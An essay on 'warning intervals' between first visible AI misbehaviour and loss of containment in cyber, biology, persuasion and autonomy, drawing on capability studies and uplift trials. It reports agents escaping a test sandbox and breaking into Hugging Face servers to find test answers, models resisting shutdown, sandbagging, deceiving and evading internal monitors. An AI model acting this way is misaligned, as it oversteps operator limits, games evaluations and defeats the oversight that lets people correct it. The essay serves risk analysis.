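# Warning intervals in different domains of AI risk: cyber, biology, persuasion and autonomy

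## What a warning interval is and which dangers are compared

A warning interval is the time between the first visible misuse or misbehaviour of artificial intelligence (AI) in one area of danger and the point at which people can no longer contain AI there. Writers on AI risk usually call the first event a "warning shot". The essay *Warning shots* disputes the common assumption that governments will do nothing about large-scale AI risk until an AI causes serious damage. If that assumption is right, the time left after the damage matters a great deal, and it may differ between cyberattacks, biological weapons, persuasion and AI systems that act on their own.

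An AI model is a computer program, usually trained on data, that turns inputs into outputs such as text or code. An AI agent is a model that can plan, carry out multi-step tasks, and act by creating files, using the web or delegating to other agents, with little or no human oversight. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download and modify, so its developer cannot monitor its use or withdraw it. These definitions follow *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, to which more than 100 people from companies, universities, governments and civil society contributed. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, and a benchmark is an evaluation with a standard set of scored tasks.

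### Opening date, closing date and response time

The opening date, V, is the date of the first visible misbehaviour, misuse or failed attempt in a domain that a responder could act on. The closing date, U, is the date from which available defences can no longer contain AI capability in that domain. The warning interval is the difference:

W = U − V

The warning interval, W, is negative if containment fails before anyone notices anything. A positive interval is long enough only if W is greater than the response time, R, which is the time needed to turn a warning into working safeguards.

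For example, in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well the models could exploit software flaws. They escaped the test environment, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's servers to look for the test's answers. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the break-in began on 11 July and Hugging Face shut the models out on 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its models were responsible.

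Any of those four days could count as the opening date, but the last clause of the definition narrows the choice to a day when somebody could act. Hugging Face could close its own systems as soon as it saw the intrusion. OpenAI could not correct its models or its test environment until it knew about the attack, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was unaware of what its agents were doing. For a regulator concerned with AI rather than ordinary hacking, 21 July is therefore the sensible choice. Nobody knows the closing date, but if, for illustration, it were 21 July 2028, W would be 24 months. Defenders would then finish six months early if safeguards took 18 months to build, and six months late if they took 30.

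A ten-day gap between event and attribution makes little difference on that scale, but the gap can be much longer. In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, Bouke (2026) audited 22 published incidents in which agents overstepped, or tried to overstep, the limits their operators had set. In one, an OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June 2026. The company detected this on 11 August and disclosed it on 24 September, 98 days after the event. The Australian intrusion happened three weeks before the one at Hugging Face but became public ten weeks after it. Dating warnings from when events happened, instead of when people learned of them, therefore overstates how much time defenders had.

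Measuring the interval also requires a judgement about which event counts as first. The same audit includes a May 2025 experiment, published that July, in which models resisted being shut down inside a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. Counting this staged experiment as the first event for autonomy makes the interval a year longer, while excluding it means disregarding evidence that was visible for that year. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that in practice people define a warning shot circularly, as whatever event convinces them of the risk. Asking whether a responder *could* have acted on the evidence avoids this circularity, but it leaves much room for dispute over particular cases and doesn't explain what actually makes people act.

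### The four domains

In the cyber domain, the danger is AI that finds flaws in software and uses them to break into computer systems. Defenders also use AI to find flaws, and the Singapore Consensus reports that new models have raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%.

The biology domain, which here includes chemistry, covers AI help with making or spreading pathogens and toxic agents. This work has so far required knowledge and practical skill that few people have, and the fear is that AI will give both to many more.

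Persuasion covers the use of AI to influence or manipulate individuals or whole populations. Autonomy covers agents that go beyond what their operators approved and, in extreme cases, evade correction or shutdown.

### Two ways of losing containment

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts influence, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks under malicious use, where a person intends the harm, and loss of control under malfunctions, where the harm comes from the system itself. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, defines the two sides more exactly as misuse and misalignment. Both involve harm against the developer's intent, but in misuse a user deliberately instructs the AI to cause it, while in misalignment the AI causes it knowingly. The paper treats harm that the AI did not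 foresee as a mistake, which is neither misuse nor misalignment.

The definitions overlap in practice. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it steal its own parameters. The Hugging Face break-in is better classed as misalignment than as a mistake, because the DeepMind definition depends on knowledge rather than malice, and the independent investigation that Bouke cites found that the agents "knew hacking Hugging Face was out of scope". Philip Torr of the University of Oxford made it sound more like a mistake when he told Scientific American, for *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, that the model was not malicious and was only doing what its developers had optimised it to do. The event was a warning about autonomy, because no one had told the agents to attack the company, and about cyber, because it showed what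 the models could do to a real company's network.

"Uncontainable" means different things on the two sides. For misuse, it depends on how many people have the harmful capability. While only one company's model has it, the company can refuse requests, restrict access or switch the model off. Once an open-weight model has the same capability, users can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. The Singapore Consensus estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. Once such a model is released, containment depends on defences outside the model, such as software patches or the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The closing date is when those defences can no longer cope with what so many people can do.

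When the danger comes from the AI itself, the number of holders hardly matters, because one system may be enough. *Q&A* (2026), an interview published by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes loss of control as models diverging so far from their authorised constraints that a human operator can no longer prevent or limit the outcome. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) adds that regaining control must be highly difficult or impossible. The July break-in does not meet that standard, because Hugging Face expelled the agents in two days. The IST interview also predicts that control would slip "gradually, and then suddenly". If so, the closing date for autonomy may be hard to identify even in hindsight.

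The warnings follow the same division. A cyber or biology warning is typically a person caught using a model to cause harm, or a test suggesting that a model could help such a person. Anthropic, another leading developer, reported in 2025 that attackers had used its model for a set of largely automated cyberattacks. In biology, several developers say that their evaluations no longer rule out a "high" risk of misuse. In both domains a human supplies the intent, and an observer mainly needs to know how capable the model is and who can get access to it.

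Autonomy warnings concern what the system is disposed to do. Researchers have watched models sabotage human control, underperform on tests to hide their abilities, and deceive. According to *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, studies have not yet established which combination of these behaviours marks a system that is approaching loss of control, and which behaviours are isolated failures in particular tests. A responder who sees a model cheat on a coding test may therefore not know what the danger is, whereas one who sees a model give expert help with a pathogen knows roughly what to fear. Persuasion mostly resembles cyber and biology in this respect, since people usually direct the campaigns, but the number of people with access to a persuasive model is a poor measure of whether an audience can still resist it.

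### Thresholds, harmful events and loss of containment

News about AI danger often conflates four events that can happen years apart or in an unexpected order. A model passes a benchmark threshold when it reaches a certain score on a test. It passes a policy threshold when it reaches a level of capability at which its developer has promised to act. A harmful event damages or intrudes on a real person or organisation. Loss of containment is the event that ends the warning interval.

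*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out two capability levels in OpenAI's policy on severe risks. A model at High could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model at Critical could open new routes to severe harm and needs safeguards during development as well. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

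On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's agentic use for risky actions. Less than four weeks later, it released the model to the public, and its *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical.

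Crossing the policy threshold triggered a list of obligations but did not stop Astra's release. The crossing itself was not a harmful event. The harmful event, a break-in, had already happened in July, and Astra had no part in it. The models behind it were an unreleased one and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had assessed as High. A responder who waited for a model to reach Critical, the framework's top level, before worrying about real intrusions would have been a month late. The release was not a loss of containment either, provided that the safeguards hold. For containment, the safety overview's less noticed finding that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors matters more than the Critical label. Astra did this in tests designed to provoke it, while carrying out sabotage that the testers had requested.

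Benchmark scores are even less direct evidence of the closing date, and they can overstate or understate the danger. The Singapore Consensus notes that agents are less reliable on real tasks than benchmarks suggest, and that some models now recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour, which can make a dangerous model look safe.

Policy thresholds are also unevenly spread across the domains. OpenAI's 2025 framework tracked biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It listed long-range autonomy and self-replication only as research topics, without mature thresholds, and moved persuasion out of the framework. The pattern extends beyond OpenAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria. These policies are meant to specify what protection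 each level of risk requires. The paper found that they concentrate on predefined categories such as cyber offence and weapons of mass destruction, while measures against loss of control remain "vastly underdeveloped". Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. An official warning is therefore more likely to come first in cyber or biology than in autonomy or persuasion, regardless of which domain is closest to its closing date.

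### Whether useful warnings will come

One school of thought expects weak AI systems to try to pursue aims of their own and fail, publicly and many times, before a strong one succeeds. AI abilities are uneven, so a model may be expert at writing code but poor at judging whether anyone is watching. Developers also replace their models every few months, which would give a model with its own aims a reason to act before it was strong enough to succeed.

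Shah and colleagues rely on a related assumption, which they call continuity, that general capabilities will not leap ahead without a correspondingly large increase in computing power and research effort. This allows developers to test their safety methods on each generation of models and find flaws as they appear. But continuity doesn't limit how fast progress can happen. If AI comes to automate AI research, Shah and colleagues warn, progress could leave "very little calendar time in which to notice and react". Continuity is therefore a reason to expect an opening date, but not a long interval after it.

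*Will there be warning shots?*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the opposing case. It argues that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far beyond human ability, would not make a clumsy attempt that alerted people to the danger, so any disaster people survive will almost certainly come from a much weaker system and may teach them the wrong lesson. The essay also argues that danger does not grow in proportion to ability. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, and a model may never behave in an unmistakably alarming way while it is still too weak to do serious harm. Instead, people see a series of ambiguous incidents, each slightly worse than the last, and none counts as news because something similar has happened before.

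When the essay was published in August 2025, AIs had tried to escape only in contrived laboratory settings. That stopped being true the following July. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) called the attack on Hugging Face a warning shot, and Bouke reports that the United Nations' scientific panel on AI treated it as an early warning of loss of human control. For autonomy, the claim that nothing visible will happen beforehand has therefore failed in its simplest form, though it could still be true that nothing *useful* will happen. *Warning shots*, written after the incident, counts it as a less harmful warning that can draw attention to the problem, but maintains that a single AI incident could kill everyone and that a larger warning in advance is far from guaranteed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race between developers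 as a game and concludes that a warning alone changes little while the rewards for winning stay the same.

Much of this argument concerns a system clever enough to hide its intentions, so it does not carry over neatly to the other domains. A criminal with a mediocre hacking tool has no superintelligence to hide the failures. Someone attempting a biological attack might fail in private, and the first attempt anyone notices could be the one that succeeds. The optimists could be right about one domain and the pessimists about another.

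A single figure for how much warning AI will give can be misleading because it can hide differences between domains. If the intervals in four domains were 36, 30, 24 and minus 2 months, the average would be 22 months. That would seem like enough time if safeguards take a year to build, but in the fourth domain containment would have failed two months before anyone noticed a problem. How likely is such a spread? If a single underlying ability drives progress in all four domains, their dangerous skills should at least arrive at about the same time.

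## Does one general ability raise all the dangerous skills together?

A model that beats another on mathematics tests usually beats it on coding and science tests too. Whatever produces all of these scores may also produce skill at hacking, biology, persuasion and acting autonomously, which is the argument for expecting the dangerous skills to arrive together. It is much less certain that the pattern extends to all four, and even skills that rise together need not become dangerous at the same time.

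### How much one number explains

Researchers measure the pattern with principal component analysis. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescale the columns so that every test counts equally. They then find the weighted sum of test scores that spreads the models furthest apart. This sum is the first principal component, and its share of the variance is how much of the total variation between models it accounts for. The second component does the same for the variation that remains. If the first component accounts for a large share of the variance and every test has a positive weight in it, that is evidence of a general capability factor, a single statistical dimension that explains much of the variation in AI scores across many tests.

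*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a post from the AI research group Epoch AI, applied this method to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines 39 benchmarks into one score for each model, which predicts most of the model's individual results well. The first component captured about half the variance, with positive and fairly similar weights on the main benchmarks. The second was only borderline significant when Epoch compared it with random data. It had positive weights on agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weights on vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch named it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. This component is weak, but it is relevant to the four domains because cyberattacks and autonomous operation depend heavily on agentic skill.

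Epoch AI separately compared 17 benchmarks using rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests rank models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73 over all pairs of tests, 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on one coding test is therefore nearly as good a guide to its rank in mathematics as to its rank on another coding test. Epoch sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", with no category for dangerous skills.

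### The effect of pooling old and new models

Some of this agreement comes from comparing models of very different ages. A 2025 model outscores a 2019 one on almost any test, so test scores will be highly correlated in a sample that spans those years, even if models of the same age have quite different strengths. Epoch AI lists this among the limits of its figures, and notes that one of its benchmarks has scores for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). In such a sample, two skills would look correlated even if developers had improved each through entirely separate work.

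Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove this effect. For 19 models with scores on the same five tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science, the first component explained 90% of the variance. When he subtracted the score predicted by each model's release date, the share fell to 77%. Models that did better than their release date predicted on one test therefore still tended to do so on the others.

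Krakauer also argues that the factor has weakened. On four tests, the first component's share was 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% for those released in the next six months, and 64% for those released from September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering began to appear. He attributes the fall to specialisation, as developers stopped following a single recipe of larger models and more data.

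The last figure is very weak evidence, because only four models from that period had scores on all four tests. Krakauer acknowledges that this is too few for a significance test. Chance could easily produce the result. When he randomly shuffled the scores of seven models on the same tests as a control, one shuffle in twenty still gave a first component of 64% or more, and a share that high would occur more often with four models. The earlier part of the decline is better supported. On the five-test set, the share fell from 92% to 77% between the first two periods, with seven models in each.

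A much larger sample gives a similar number. Ilić and Gignac (2024), whose work Krakauer cites for comparison, analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance. But 64% and 66% are not equivalent, because the share depends on how many tests there are. If K tests all correlate with one another at r, the first component's share is:

share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

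If tests have an average correlation of 0.5, the first factor explains 63% of the variance across four tests and 51% across 39. Krakauer's high figures are therefore partly due to his short list of tests, and Epoch's "about half" does not mean that Epoch found a much weaker factor.

Researchers also disagree about what the factor is. Ilić and Gignac call it achievement rather than intelligence. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, objects that factor studies of this kind leave out model size, and that the dominant factor they find is largely a stand-in for it. When Kearns included size in the statistical model, the dominant factor disappeared. This is only partly reassuring for someone worried about several dangers at once, because if size raises every skill, the skills will still rise together whenever developers build larger models. But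 whether they rise together would then depend on how developers spend their money, which can change.

### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so developers can only improve a model by raising that ability, which makes it better at everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability has to be improved separately, and developers improve all of them because customers want them all. AlphaGo fits the contingent world, since it was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models looked more like the deep world, because training them only to predict text made them better than specialised systems at many language tasks.

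Epoch treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent view because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data might be stronger evidence, though what a model learns from that data could also carry over to other tasks.

If the deep view is right, a developer can't hold back one dangerous skill without holding back the whole model, and progress on ordinary tests is a sign of progress in all four domains. If the contingent view is right, a dangerous skill improves quickly only if people pay for it or for something that overlaps with it. Hacking clearly has such an overlap, since customers want agents that can find and repair faults in software, and finding a fault is the first step in exploiting it.

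Epoch suggests testing the two views with a benchmark of something unusual that models have not been trained on. Dangerous skills are reasonable candidates, because developers mostly do not sell them and sometimes try to suppress them.

### Tests that include dangerous skills

Few factor studies include such tests. The benchmarks with the most weight in Epoch's first component, and those in Krakauer's main analyses, cover ordinary subjects such as science, mathematics and coding. An older exception is Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*. They built a general capability score from 12 ordinary benchmarks, on which the first component explained 71% of the variance among chat models, and compared it with scores on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a test of hazardous knowledge. The rank correlation with general capability was 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86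 for cybersecurity. (The paper prints these as negative numbers because it counts less hazardous knowledge as a better score.)

That is good evidence that hazardous knowledge in biology and cyber rose together. However, the sample ranged from models with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of the time, so the pooling problem is severe. Training compute predicted hazardous knowledge about as well as the capability score did, as one would expect from Kearns's argument. The test also measures what a model knows rather than whether it can carry out the tasks an attacker needs done.

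The link looks weaker on practical tasks. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published results for seven models that all scored between 85.5% and 90.2% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the same models ranged from 16.7% to 73.5%. The model that came last on all three science and knowledge tests came second on Cybench. Seven models is a small sample, and MMLU-Pro doesn't distinguish well between good models now that they all score near the top. Still, a responder who used general knowledge to judge these models' hacking ability would have badly misjudged at least one of them.

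In biology and chemistry, *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, compared models' accuracy on a full bank of questions with their accuracy on a more specialised subset. Accuracy was up to 16.8 points lower on the subset, and 14.8 points lower for the recent model Kimi K3. *FUSE* concludes that general scientific proficiency overstates operational knowledge of hazards. The two scores could still be strongly correlated, since the specialised score could be lower than the general one by a constant amount, but the specialised score would reach any given level later.

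Persuasion may depend on general ability only up to a point. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) describes a large human study by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) in which larger models were more persuasive. Most of their advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for basic task completion, such as staying on topic. If this holds generally, further gains in mathematics or coding may add little to the persuasiveness of a model that can already stay on topic.

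For autonomy, it helps to separate what a model can do from what it tends to do. Many ordinary agentic benchmarks come close to measuring the ability to carry out a long task without help, but not the tendency to misbehave. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how readily models would use dangerous capabilities, including the ability to copy themselves, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's safety and its general quality as rated by users. A study by Zaman and colleagues (2026), also described in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ranked six models by how often they manipulated people in six settings. The rankings barely agreed from one setting to another, with an average correlation of 0.055.

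Some bad tendencies are stronger in more capable models. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.67 between capability and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. But there is no sign of a general factor for misbehaviour like the one for ability. The case for a shared cause is therefore strongest for knowledge in cyber and biology, weaker for persuasion, and weakest for the part of autonomy that depends on a model's dispositions.

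### Why correlated skills can become dangerous at different times

Correlation measures whether two scores move together, not how high they are. Suppose three successive models score 40, 60 and 80 on a hacking test and 10, 30 and 50 on a biology test. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated. But if 50 is the danger threshold on both tests, the second model is the first to reach it in hacking, and the third is the first to reach it in biology.

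The same is true of thresholds on a shared index. If danger begins at level G₁ in one domain and at level G₂ in another, and the index rises by g points a year, the domains cross their thresholds (G₂ − G₁)/g years apart. An index rising 14 points a year takes six months to get from one threshold to another 7 points higher. If progress doubles to 28 points a year, the gap shrinks to three months.

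This arithmetic also applies to the warning interval within each domain. Suppose that, with defences held fixed, the first misuse anyone could act on comes 14 points before containment fails in cyber, but only 7 points before it fails in biology. If general ability rises 14 points a year, the intervals are 12 months in cyber and 6 in biology. If it rises 28 points a year, they are 6 and 3. Faster general progress shortens both intervals in the same proportion, so the cyber interval remains twice as long. If safeguards take eight months to build, defenders have enough time only in cyber, and only at the slower pace. Nobody has measured these distances, and they may differ between domains because they depend on the kind of harm and on the defences.

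METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, found that AI skills can improve at similar rates while differing widely in level. Its measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR's 2025 study, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, used existing benchmarks to estimate 50% horizons in several fields. Horizons in software, mathematics and science questions were between 50 and 200 minutes or longer, and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its visual interface were 40 to 100 times shorter, but were growing at a similar rate.

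METR put computer use about two years behind the other fields. The gap is a factor of 40 to 100, or five to seven doublings, which take roughly two years at four months each. If two dangerous domains were that far apart, one could be impossible to contain before the other had produced its first serious incident. Growth rates can also differ. Tesla's self-driving system improved by only about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months.

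These estimates are noisy, because for several benchmarks METR had only overall scores and had to assume how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. They also date from when the best models had horizons of a few hours at most. METR left tests of dangerous capabilities to future work, naming CVE-Bench (software vulnerabilities) and ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols).

METR keeps its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* up to date, but the page still refers readers to the 2025 study for comparisons between fields. Its tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so they cannot show whether biology or persuasion has kept pace. Other researchers now estimate time horizons for cyber alone. METR has also warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

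### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI provided something closer to an experiment when it released its open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026. At first, the model's results seemed to support the contingent view. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reported that K3 scored close to leading Western models on popular benchmarks but lagged far behind them in cyber. The cyber result came from a joint evaluation by British and American government testers, which The Decoder covered in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

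But K3 also lagged in mathematics, so the popular benchmarks may instead have overstated its general ability, which the cyber results reflected more accurately. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's model Fable, and The Decoder noted that the weak cyber results fit that allegation. A model trained to copy another's answers might do well on familiar tests without gaining all of the ability that produced those answers.

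Moonshot released K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields. In this form of training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily as this training increased. Moonshot traced the rise to security-related text in its general training data and to security exercises among the reinforcement learning tasks. For the open release, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

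Moonshot then compared versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro trained with and without the removed data. Each had to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The version trained on all the data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version, trained without the removed data, solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

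When Moonshot took out the material that most obviously taught hacking, the score fell by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the 57.2 points gained since K3. That fraction somewhat understates the effect, because scores bunch together near the top of a test. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, and on a log-odds scale, which corrects for the bunching, the removal undid a little over a quarter of the gain. On either measure, most of the improvement in hacking remained.

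This favours the deep view for coding and hacking. A defender of the contingent view can reply that the two were never unrelated abilities, and that both versions inherited whatever security knowledge K3 already had. Both replies are fair, and they limit what the experiment can show about other domains. Hacking skill seems to come with coding skill, but testing whether skill with pathogens does too would require a similar experiment with biological data.

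The same release also shows that linked skills can grow at different rates. On Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks, the score rose only from 55.95% for K3 to 61.2% for K3.1 Pro, while the hacking score more than doubled even with the data removed. Points on the two tests are not equivalent, but anyone watching only the coding score would have had little reason to expect such a jump in hacking.

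Independent testing confirms that the released model is highly capable at hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports results on three new cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which an AI must carry out a multi-step attack. K3.1 Pro did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which represented the frontier of closed models in June 2026, although neither completed the hardest range. Moonshot had gone from trailing by a wide margin in July to roughly matching a four-month-old frontier model in October, after deliberately holding its model back. Its restraint also did not keep the stronger hacking skill from becoming publicly available. Constantin reports that, by Moonshot's own count, the rival open model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the same hacking tasks.

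## Gradual and sudden harm: biology compared with cyber and persuasion

Even if AI gained skill at the same speed in every domain, harm might not grow at the same speed. Harm is gradual when each gain in ability adds some damage. For example, a fraudster whose messages fool 2% of their targets instead of 1% has twice as many victims. Harm is sudden when little happens until every necessary step works, as with making a pathogen, where doing nine-tenths of the work produces no pathogen. The common view is that harm is sudden in biology, gradual in persuasion and somewhere in between in cyber. If that is right, persuasion and cyber should produce small incidents well before large ones, while in biology a large incident might come without any small ones first.

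### How steady progress can look sudden

Suppose an attack has n steps, all of which must succeed, and the chance of success at each step is p. Then:

overall success = pⁿ

A realistic value of n for a cyberattack is 32, the number of steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network in UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. The table gives the attacker's overall success rate for 32 steps, with one try at each step and with two.

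| Success per step | Overall, one try | Overall, two tries |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.001% | 5% |
| 80% | 0.08% | 27% |
| 90% | 3% | 72% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% |
| 98% | 52% | 99% |
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% |

With one try, raising the success rate per step from 80% to 90% adds about three percentage points to the overall success rate, while raising it from 90% to 99% adds 69. Anyone who counted only completed attacks would think AI had suddenly learned to attack, even though it had been improving at every step all along.

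The formula assumes that the steps are independent, so that success at one doesn't change an attacker's chance of success at the next. This is rarely true of people. If the average is 90% per step because nine attackers in ten can do everything and the tenth can do nothing, then 90% of attackers finish, not the 3% the formula gives. Real groups of attackers fall between these extremes.

The figures in the one-try column also apply only if a single failure ends the attempt. If each try at a step succeeds 90% of the time, allowing a second try at every step raises the attacker's overall chance of success from 3% to 72%. Retries also spread the rise in overall success over a wider range of ability, so it looks less abrupt. But they help only if the attacker notices the failure and is able to repeat the step. A hacker can often rerun a program in seconds, unless a defender has noticed the first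 try, whereas a failed laboratory step can set the work back by days.

Steps also differ in difficulty, which can make a long chain behave like a short one. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a harmless three-day task given to ten Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience. Three of the five who had an AI model as well as the internet finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. Nine of the ten got through the first day, and everyone who reached the third day passed it, so the second day decided most of the outcomes. When one step is the bottleneck, overall success rises roughly in line with skill at that step, rather than suddenly. Ten people are far too few to show whether the AI helped, and staff assisted those who got stuck.

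### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

AI clearly helps novices write biology protocols. In UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the practical effect depends on how often the internet group succeeded. A success rate of 10% in that group would imply 34% with AI, and 50% would imply 82%. The institute scored protocols out of ten, treated a score below five as missing something essential, and checked the scoring by testing selected protocols in a laboratory.

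*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it, and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The AI models alone often outperformed the novices using them, so the novices were not getting everything they could from the models.

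The largest test of hands-on work gave a very different result. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial from June to August 2025, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models plus the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biological requests. Participants worked without guidance in four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that mimic parts of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

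Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference well within chance. With so few completions, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, so it cannot rule out a moderate benefit. An effect as large as the one on written protocols is unlikely, because if AI had multiplied the odds by 4.7, about 19 people in the AI group should have finished.

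The AI group made more partial progress, leading at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In the task of growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a model they chose after seeing the data, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A chain of steps would produce small gains at most steps and no visible gain at the end, but so would a weak effect with a lot of noise. The trial data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

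### Why written and practical success diverge

Writing a good plan and running a successful experiment require different skills. When an AI gives a wrong answer, a novice may act on it, while an expert can spot the error and ask a better question. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching than by reading, and both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Many participants in the trial used AI in limited ways, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to it. Heavier use didn't predict success at growing cells in that trial, but in UK AISI's internal studies, novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed at laboratory tasks.

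The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to put into words. If it were the main obstacle, better chatbots would change little. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts and found another cause. In one core task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials, and only 12 of them succeeded. But many of the 56 had asked for several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt. Counting only those 29, the success rate at the hands-on stage was as high as 41%, rather than 21%.

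Much of the failure happened in planning, where the models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. If correct advice had given all 60 people who requested materials the right plan, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is generous, because the people who got the plan right may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, the trial's result depended partly on the quality of the models, which has since changed.

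Trials of this kind are slow. This one took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running, according to one of its authors, writing for METR (2026). Its results describe the AI of mid-2025, so they don't measure what novices can do with the models of late 2026.

### Is biology graded across people?

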